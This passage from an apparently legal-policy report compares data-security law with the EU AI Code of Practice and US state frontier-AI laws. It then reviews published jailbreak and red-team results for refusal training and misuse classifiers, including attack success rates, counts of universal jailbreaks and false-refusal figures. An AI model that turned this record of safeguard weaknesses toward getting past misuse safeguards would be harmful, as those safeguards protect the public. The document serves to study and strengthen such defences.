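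They imagined what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce it. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD's program lacks some measure, x, and so is not reasonably designed. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. The judge cannot tell from the order who is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC could come back and ask for y, and later for z, until the court was in effect running the company. LabMD would also risk a penalty of up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day a violation continued, without knowing in advance what it had to do.

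The judges suggested that a narrower order could have worked, such as one telling LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. The ruling had wide consequences because most of the FTC's existing data security settlements contained wording similar to the rejected order's, according to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018). The law firm expected that the FTC might have to tailor future orders to the specific deficiencies it found.

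Wyndham and LabMD are compatible because a court judging past conduct can hear evidence about costs, risks and known attacks before it decides, whereas a company under an order needs to know in advance what would violate it. For AI, a statute can keep an open term such as "state of the art" so that it does not go out of date, but an order under the statute should name the safeguard, the way to test it and the deadline. An order to OpenAI to "maintain reasonable monitoring" would be too vague, as the order in LabMD was, but an order to have a person review any account within 24 hours of its third flagged request about attacking people would be specific enough. Florida's request for an order against building new models without independent guardrails could meet the same objection unless the order defines them.

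Specific orders also have a drawback. A developer could fully comply with the 24-hour rule while its classifier flagged almost nothing, so the order would also need to require a test of how many planned attacks the classifier catches. The CNIL avoided part of the difficulty in the Free case by ordering the two companies to finish, within three months, security improvements they had already begun, so they could hardly claim not to understand the order.

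### Ohio's safe harbour and the payment card standard

A legislature can also make a standard more precise by referring to a document that specialists maintain. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies a safe harbour, a defence against claims that poor security caused a data breach. To use it, a company must have a written cybersecurity program that "reasonably conforms" to a framework named in the act. These include the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. When a framework is revised, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

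The act is voluntary and sets no minimum, so a company without such a program is not negligent for that reason alone. A company that claims the defence has to prove that it qualifies. The words "reasonably conforms" bring back some of the vagueness that troubled the judges in LabMD. NIST's framework mostly lists outcomes, such as managing who has access to a system, and leaves the means to the company. Two experts could disagree about whether a program conforms almost as easily as about whether it is reasonable.

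The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard is much more detailed. Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard impose it by contract on businesses that handle card data. It requires passwords of at least twelve characters where the system allows, critical security patches within a month, outside scans for weaknesses every three months, and a simulated attack at least once a year. It doesn't take an expert to tell whether a business missed a scan. Nevada law requires businesses that accept cards to follow the current version of the standard, and those that do are not liable for damages from a breach unless they were grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

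Detailed rules can become outdated. The standard long required users to change their passwords every 90 days. It kept this rule after NIST advised against routine changes in 2017 because people forced to change passwords often choose weak ones. Version 4, published in 2022, allows alternatives to the 90-day change. It also lets a company replace many of the prescribed measures with its own if the company documents the risks and an assessor tests the result. An AI standard could likewise state an objective and a default method, and allow a better method that passes the same test.

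There seems to be no good evidence on whether Ohio's act has reduced breaches. Such evidence would be hard to get, because companies rarely disclose which framework they follow, and those that adopt one may have been more careful to begin with.

The payment card standard appears to have a better record, but hindsight could explain it. Verizon, which investigates breaches and also sells compliance services, reported in 2015 that none of the companies whose card breaches it had investigated over ten years had been fully compliant when breached. It also found that about four in five companies failed an interim assessment, so most breached companies would have been non-compliant even if compliance made no difference. That failure rate alone probably does not explain the result. If one company in five were compliant and compliance had no effect, the chance of finding no compliant companies among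 20 breached ones would be 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. But the standard also has hundreds of detailed requirements, and an investigator who already knows that a breach occurred will nearly always find one that the company had missed.

The breach at the retailer Target shows why critics say that companies comply on paper. Target's chief executive said that assessors had certified the company under the standard in September 2013. By the end of that year, hackers had stolen about 40 million card numbers. The staff of a US Senate committee later reported that Target appeared not to have responded to alerts from its security software. A yearly assessment can establish that a company has such software, but it is much less likely to reveal how employees will respond to its alerts. The Tumbler Ridge suits allege a similar failure to act on a warning.

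The GDPR deals with this objection better than a full safe harbour does. Under Article 32, an organisation may use its adherence to an approved code of conduct or certification scheme as one element in showing compliance, but the court still examines how the measures worked. This gives developers less certainty than a safe harbour would, which is reasonable while nobody knows whether a given framework for AI safeguards prevents harm.

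### What AI misuse safeguards can borrow

Data security law's rules on proof apply well to AI misuse safeguards. A court can treat a successful jailbreak as a reason to investigate without treating it as proof of fault, and can put the burden of proof on the developer. It can also require safeguards to work in practice, and be stricter when the jailbreak method was already public.

The comparison is weaker for the safeguards themselves. A company can usually keep strangers out of its customer database altogether, but a chatbot is meant to answer strangers, and stronger protection tends to make it refuse more legitimate requests. Repairs to a model are also less reliable and harder to check. Installing the right software patch normally closes the hole, and an auditor can confirm it by checking the version number. After a developer retrains a model against one jailbreak, a reworded version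 may still work, and the developer can only find out by testing the model again.

Data security also has better records than AI misuse does, starting with breaches. The GDPR requires organisations to report most breaches to the authorities, and every American state has a law on notifying victims. For AI misuse, the AI Incident Database collects cases, largely from news reports, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of misuse they have detected. These sources show how misuse happens but not how often, because developers choose which cases to describe and nobody counts the ones they fail to detect. Legal duties to report serious AI incidents are still new. A court would therefore have little evidence for estimating P in Hand's formula.

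AI security has a closer equivalent to shared lists of software vulnerabilities. Since 1999 the CVE program has numbered publicly known software flaws, and the US cybersecurity agency keeps a list of those that attackers are exploiting, with a date by which federal agencies must fix each one. With dated information of this kind, IMY could say that Miljödata had installed software with a flaw that had been public for more than a year. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE program, also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems that includes jailbreaks. ATLAS describes families of methods, so it could help a court decide whether a type of attack was known, but it does not record which models resisted a particular jailbreak on a particular day.

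Some of the more specific knowledge is private. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Sharing it may help them fix weaknesses sooner, but an injured person cannot consult it to show what the industry knew.

The largest gap is in insurers' data. Cyber insurers ask customers which security measures they use and can later compare the answers with those customers' claims. The British government reports 92% fewer insurance claims from organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic certification scheme. This may be because careful organisations are more likely to get certified, an explanation insurers can begin to test against their records. Some insurers have moved towards avoiding the risk from generative AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard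 policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers that use these clauses will have few claims to help them learn which safeguards reduce losses.

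## The EU Code of Practice and American state laws on frontier AI

Data security cases usually begin after a breach, but the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that apply to developers of the most advanced AI models before any harm occurs. The EU's code of practice defines "state of the art", while the two states require developers to publish and follow their own safety rules.

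### Article 55 and the code's legal standing

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU, for example to public health or safety. *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires developers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents.

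Article 55 of the EU AI Act uses "state of the art" to describe the tests, but not in the duty to mitigate risks. A developer could therefore use the best available tests, find that its safeguards are weak, and still dispute how much better the Act requires them to be.

The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in some of the detail of the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can show compliance with the Act by adhering to the code, as the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This option lasts only until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A developer that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. The code still informs the Commission's assessment of those means, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI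 Models under the EU AI Act*.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers misuse. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such developers, so the chapter probably has no effect on many of the signatories.

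Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can request documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and require a developer to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission does not yet seem to have specified in an enforcement decision what "state of the art" requires.

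The safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. A single shooting like the one in Florida probably does not count as a systemic risk. But if it had happened in the EU, a signatory in OpenAI's position might have had to report it within ten days of learning that its model had been involved in a death.

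### Best practice, state of the art and "appropriate"

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter, including a glossary that defines three terms most laws leave open.

| Term | Meaning in the code | How someone could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | What developers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks at a given time | Find out what the developers accept |
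| State of the art | The "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which must lie beyond best practice | Compare how well methods work, including those that developers have not accepted |
| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative | Look at the risk and what it takes to control it |

A survey of developers could establish best practice but not the state of the art, because a method may be at the forefront before any developer has accepted it. In the imagined case of the research group that can detect a plan across months of chat, developers might all agree that screening single messages is best. Such screening would then be best practice, while the group's method could be the state of the art. The code's definition includes research and does not require proof in practice, so it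 may be more demanding than the middle level of the German test.

If every developer accepted the group's method as the best, it would become best practice. Taken literally, the definition would then require the state of the art to lie beyond that method, even if nobody knew of anything better. It makes more sense to treat the best known method as state of the art whether or not developers agree on it. "Beyond best practice" would then mean only that agreement among developers is not enough to make a method state of the art.

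The code does not appoint anyone to identify the forefront, so each developer initially decides where it lies for its own models. A signatory that relies on a method as best practice or state of the art must keep a record of why it chose that method and give the AI Office the justification on request. A developer has an incentive to conclude that the forefront is close to what it already does.

The AI Office is in a better position to judge because it receives a report on each signatory's models and safeguards, so it can compare measures that the companies hide from one another. But if it fined a company for lacking a type of classifier that appeared only in a competitor's confidential report, the company could not have known that the state of the art had advanced. European product liability law avoids this problem by counting only accessible knowledge, and the AI Office could do the same.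 It could also make more knowledge accessible by publishing general descriptions of what works. The EU's Court of Justice may make the final decision, since it can review and change the Commission's fines.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office enforces definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena wants a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible. The complaint that nobody compels developers to disclose them is slightly too strong for the Code's signatories, who must record their key decisions for the AI Office. But the AI Office has to ask for these records, and the public cannot see them.

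A framework that follows the code's headings is not necessarily state of the art. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that draws mainly on the code. METR interprets the commitment to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework as requiring developers to meet and exceed best practice, and says it does not believe its own template is state of the art.

### How robust is "sufficiently robust"?

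Under recital (a), one of the introductory statements that guide the code's interpretation, appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. A developer might meet this exception, and do without the newest classifier, if its model contained too little biological knowledge to help anyone make a weapon, even after experts had tried hard to draw that knowledge out. Developers of more capable models could rarely use the exception, because nobody can conclusively rule out another jailbreak. Read strictly, the recital therefore requires the state of the art for most models of concern. However, the word "often" leaves some room for argument, and a recital does not impose a duty of its own.

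Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. It does not mention the state of the art. The developer can choose among measures such as filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, refusal training and giving access first to vetted users, but must take into account how it releases the model. Refusal training may be good enough as one layer of protection for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it is much weaker protection for a model that people can download and retrain.

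Safeguards are sufficient if they keep the systemic risk acceptable, and the developer itself writes the criteria for what is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case users get around the safeguards. But the tiers mainly measure what the model can do, and the developer need only give a "high-level description" of the safeguards each tier requires. For example, it could write that a model able to guide a student through making a known virus needs "strong classifiers", without giving any figure for how strong.

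The AI Office can reject a poor justification, but it would have more trouble rejecting a plausible one because recital (a) and the acceptance criteria imply different standards. A developer may argue that the remaining risk is acceptable under its own framework, and the AI Office may reply that the risk is not conclusively ruled out and a better safeguard exists. The AI Office has the stronger argument if that safeguard already works in another company's service. The developer can reasonably say that a safeguard found only in a research paper does not yet meet the definition of "appropriate", which requires it to be suitable.

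The code is more specific about testing. Under Appendix 3.3, a developer must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to test its safeguards, and must test them more thoroughly the more it relies on them. A light test of a classifier may be enough if the model could not help with a biological weapon even without safeguards, but the developer needs to test the classifier much more deeply if it is the only thing that keeps users from getting that help. The developer must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

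The code also sets requirements for the quality of the tests. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the likely attackers are. They must also have enough time, and the code gives 20 business days as an example that suits most evaluations. Developers must normally also use external evaluators. The report to the AI Office must explain how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs.

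None of these provisions sets a pass mark. A red team might need 10 hours or 1,000 to find a universal jailbreak, and the code does not specify which result is sufficiently robust. This is reasonable, because a fixed number could soon become too easy or impossible to meet as attacks and safeguards change. But without a number or a common test, the AI Office cannot simply rank developers by their reports. GovAI finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. If one company gave students 100 hours to break its safeguards and another gave experts 10, the hours alone would not show which safeguards were stronger. An order to make safeguards "sufficiently robust" would also be as hard to enforce as the FTC's order against LabMD.

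### Comparison with a safe reference model

Appendix 2 compares a new model with an earlier reference model. A developer may treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. Third, the developer knows of no difference, including in the safeguards, that would make the new model materially riskier. A model that qualifies needs less scrutiny, and its developer does not have to bring in external evaluators for that risk.

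A reference model must either have gone through the code's full assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. The second option is lenient, because a model from early 2025 can qualify even if its developer never tested it to the code's standard, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable. A developer that relies on a reference model must also know a great deal about it, such as its architecture and safeguards, so it will usually choose one of its own models.

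This comparison favours less capable models and gives little weight to stronger safeguards. Suppose the reference model answers 40% of the questions on a virology test. A new model with the same classifier could qualify if it scored 38%, but a model that scored 60% would not, even if its classifier were ten times as hard to defeat. A regulator could adapt the idea by requiring a new classifier to resist the same attacks at least as well as the old one. Developers would first have to agree on which attacks to use.

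### Updates and guidance since 2025

When the Commission published the code, the chairs who led drafting of the safety chapter asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to publish continuing guidance and set up a unit to follow new technical developments.

The code does not seem to have been revised since, and the Commission's page on it mentioned no revision in September 2026. Later guidance covers other subjects, and none of it appears to explain how robust a safeguard must be. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains who in a company should be responsible for systemic risk and includes a detailed checklist. The AI Office has also reported on a workshop about who qualifies as an external evaluator. It chairs a taskforce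 of signatories, which has discussed how to forecast dangerous capabilities, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. In July the taskforce went on to discuss monitoring models after release (CADE, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*).

Developers' duties under the code can change faster than its text. A signatory must update its report to the AI Office if better evaluation methods cast serious doubt on its earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update every six months. The code therefore requires developers to keep up with progress in testing, but each developer makes the initial judgment about whether that progress matters for its own model.

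### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

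Under the statute, as quoted by METR, the framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This does not oblige the company to meet any particular standard. "Industry-consensus best practices" are close to what the EU code calls best practice, and California does not require measures at the forefront that go beyond them.

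The company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives companies a reason to make vague commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. For example, one developer might promise not to release a model if a red team can find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours, while another promises "robust safeguards as appropriate". If red teams find a universal jailbreak for each model in 80 hours, the first developer has to delay its release or risk a fine. The second could probably release its model without breaking its promise, although its safeguards are no better.

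A company can also lower its standard without anyone's approval. If it makes a material change to its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places similar duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to review their safety protocols every year against changes in industry best practices. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the act close to California's law, so developers must, as in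 California, describe how they handle outside standards and best practices. Illinois has a similar law that also requires independent audits from 2028.

One clear advantage of the American approach over the EU's is that the frameworks are public. Under the EU code, a signatory gives its full framework to the AI Office and publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. A claimant in an American court can read every large developer's framework and look for one that promises a measure the defendant left out. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that when one company commits to a measure, it becomes harder for others to call it impractical. But a promise does not prove that a safeguard exists or works, so it is weaker evidence than the radios in the tugboat case, which other tugs already had on board.

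### What developers' frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, examined how much these documents commit companies to. They assessed the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul to publish them. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. For each criterion, one researcher proposed the scores and two others checked them for consistency. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

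The assessment first appeared in December 2025. In a revised version from 2026, Anthropic scores highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere is last with 8%, and the median is 18%. Anthropic's score is still based on its May 2025 policy, not the February 2026 version, in which the company dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally.

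Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' published frameworks, not the safety of their models, so a company with good but unpublished practices would score badly. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was adequate, so a company could earn points for a very lax threshold. SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third, but it disclosed this and published its reasons for every score.

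The results for misuse safeguards are more useful than the totals. No company scored above 10% for numerical safeguard thresholds. Stelling and colleagues give "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" as an example of such a threshold, and found nothing like it in any of the frameworks. Some companies scored higher for thresholds stated in words. OpenAI scored 75% for stating that it aims to resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use, and restrict some access to vetted users. Anthropic scored 50% for a standard under which attackers with realistic resources would be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. A court could use these statements to identify a company's aims, but it would still need an expert to say whether the company had met them. No company scored above 25% for showing that its safeguards were sufficient to meet its own thresholds.

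Signing the EU code does not seem to be a good indicator of how strong a company's commitments are. xAI signed the safety chapter but scored 5% for its plans to treat risks, the lowest score of all. That score is for a framework from August 2025, a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so xAI may have made firmer commitments to the AI Office since then.

Several frameworks also tie a company's safeguards to those of its competitors. Anthropic stated in its May 2025 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in the third version of its framework. If several companies did this, each could cite the others as a reason to do less, and a standard based on industry consensus would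 weaken too. The EU code's definition protects better against this, because a method remains at the forefront of research even if companies stop using it.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would still lack numerical thresholds for misuse safeguards, because no company had set any. Commitments to protect models from theft were more precise. Google DeepMind scored 50% for numerical thresholds there because it referred to graded security levels published by the research organisation RAND. The companies had no comparable scale to cite for misuse safeguards.

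## Test results for refusal training and classifiers

None of the companies that Stelling and colleagues examined had promised a numerical result for its misuse safeguards, but developers do publish test results. A court deciding whether OpenAI's safeguards were as good as any available would probably start with these results, which include refusal rates, hours of red-teaming, false refusals and the computing power the safeguards use. Most of them come from the developers' own tests.

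### Refusal rates on fixed sets of requests

To measure refusal training, testers write a fixed set of harmful requests, send each one to the model and have a grader, often another AI model, decide whether it refused. The refusal rate is the share of requests refused. SORRY-Bench, an early benchmark of this kind, has 450 unsafe instructions, so a model that refuses 441 of them scores 98%. HarmBench, from 2024, has 510 harmful tasks. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports that HarmBench tested 18 kinds of attack on 33 models and found no attack or defence that always worked.

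These older sets are public, so a developer can train a model on the requests used to test it. Newer tests are narrower. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) uses one called BioTIER, which measures whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions and answers harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would do badly. OpenAI has its own set of jailbreaks for cyberattack requests. Its September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

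That is a large improvement, but the model still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker needs only one successful attempt. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.915^20, or about 83%. Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse all 20 for the same reason, or one success may lead it to answer every later question, and the refusal rate does not distinguish these cases. Defences that score well on fixed tests have often failed against testers who adapt because, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes, attackers typically develop new methods against defences that used to work.

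Testing with openly harmful requests would also reveal little about the Florida case, where many of the alleged questions looked innocent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. It has also improved how its cyberattack safeguards handle context from other conversations. Joshi's lawyers could cite both improvements as evidence that such safeguards are feasible. OpenAI could reply that it announced them about 17 months after the shooting, and that a method for recognising cyberattacks may not work for planned shootings.

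Refusal training can also become less effective from one version to the next. In autumn 2026 SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, using requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, earlier models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged adjusting what the model refuses after its resistance to jailbreaks declined.

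With all safeguards on, the model's classifiers blocked every request throughout, so a test of the finished product would have missed the problem. A claimant harmed by an attacker who got past the classifiers would need the result for the model alone, in the version in use on the day of the attack.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in early 2025, have an unusually full public record of tests. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow or block. A language model uses the list to generate many example questions and answers, and Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on them. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add it to the list and retrain the classifiers.

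Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. Anthropic therefore built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. This version refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests and used 23.7% more computing power.

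Anthropic's prototype went 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, but the figure of 0.38% more refusals comes from its successor. A court that combined the two results would be crediting Anthropic with a system that did not exist.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a version online for a week and challenged the public to get through eight levels of questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, only slightly more than the prototype had withstood. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

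### Cheaper classifiers in 2026

Anthropic has since rebuilt the system in steps, first replacing the two classifiers with one that processes the request and the answer together. This worked better but used 50% more compute. Anthropic then added a classifier that needs less compute to screen all traffic and send about a tenth of it to the larger one. In the final version, a "probe" does the first screening. The probe is a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity as it writes, so it adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

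Red-teamers attacked each version with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Share of real users' requests refused |
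|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. If the first version still added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the last would add less than 1%. Computing cost is part of the burden in Hand's formula. In early 2025 a developer could object that such classifiers would raise its computing bill by nearly a quarter. That objection has been much weaker since Anthropic published the cheaper design in January 2026. Competitors can read how Anthropic's classifier works, although they cannot buy it. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a cheap first filter and a more expensive second stage.

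The evidence that the last version is harder to defeat is weaker. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If the last version were no better, red-teamers would still have had roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, although red-teamers learn from each one. The improvement is probably real, but an opposing expert could fairly say that the numbers are too small to prove it.

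A legal standard that required "no universal jailbreak" would also have to say how many questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last version, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. But they also cite the 2025 definition, which requires a jailbreak to work consistently on only a majority of the questions. The one vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight, so it could count as universal under the older definition.

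### How many legitimate requests the classifiers block

Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for the last version and 0.073% for their own implementation of the 2025 design. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the later changes account for only a small part of that sevenfold difference.

The 0.05% is also not a false refusal rate, because it includes requests that the classifier was right to block and is a share of all requests, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. If one request in 1,000 concerns the kind of biology that the classifier screens for, a classifier that blocks 0.05% of all requests could be blocking half of those. A biologist would then find the model almost unusable, even if other users never noticed the blocking.

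Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that false refusal rates can differ between subjects in practice. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic reported that the model very rarely refused harmless requests in areas such as its general usage policy, users' wellbeing and political bias. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker. Anthropic had evidently concluded that most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. The low rates reported in June can still be accurate, because they covered other subjects. A court weighing the burden of a biology classifier would therefore need the false refusal rate for biology.

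### Detectors on sale and general models

Large developers mostly keep their classifiers private, but anyone can buy or download a specialised misuse detector. Mariaccia and colleagues compared five of these detectors with general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked the general models whether a request was harmful. Their test, BELLS, had 990 requests, ranging from benign to harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions.

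GPT-4 came first overall and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of benign requests. The best specialised detector, NVIDIA's NeMo, wrongly flagged 18.9% and itself relied on an older general model, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and NeMo both caught every plainly worded request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while Lakera Guard caught 63% and LLM Guard caught none. LLM Guard also wrongly flagged no benign requests, so a court should not accept a low rate of wrongly flagged requests without checking how many harmful requests the detector catches.

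Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answered requests that the same models, when asked separately, classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such requests, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A claimant could cite this finding as evidence of a reasonable alternative design, because the developer could have had its model check each request before answering. The developer would respond that these checks require extra computing and cause false refusals. At a false refusal rate of 1.5%, a service with a hundred million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block 1.5 million of them.

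The comparison has limits. GPT-4 had helped to sort the requests into benign and harmful, which could have favoured it, although Mariaccia and colleagues kept a separate set for testing it. All the models are now old, and the test used only single requests, without the answers. It also left out the in-house classifiers of companies such as Anthropic, which outsiders could not access. Those classifiers need not contradict the finding, because Anthropic makes its own by further training general language models, which combines the two approaches.

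### What developers report about their newest models

Developers publish a system card, a report on capabilities and safety tests, with most major models. In its card for Fable 5, Anthropic judged that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A jailbreak technique then prompted the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed a known problem, but it does not predict how well the classifier will block other techniques.

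In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, with additional safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the latest version, released in November, as two products built on one model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and Mythos has looser ones.

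Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separates coverage, which presumably means how much harmful use the safeguards recognise, from robustness against jailbreaks. The distinction is useful because a classifier may recognise every plain request about a subject and still be easy to fool. Caixin's *谷歌发布Gemini 4模型 强调安全防“越狱”* (2026) reports that Google first opened Argon only to trusted cybersecurity defenders and promised wider access once it had improved the safeguards. By the end of October Google had announced a newer model, Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) calls its strongest in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, and a court could not assume that results for Argon also apply to it.

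| Model | What the tests or safeguards cover | Who tested or reported, and with which requests | Result or release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | A new classifier | Anthropic, with one known jailbreak technique (Poireault) | Blocked in over 99% of cases |
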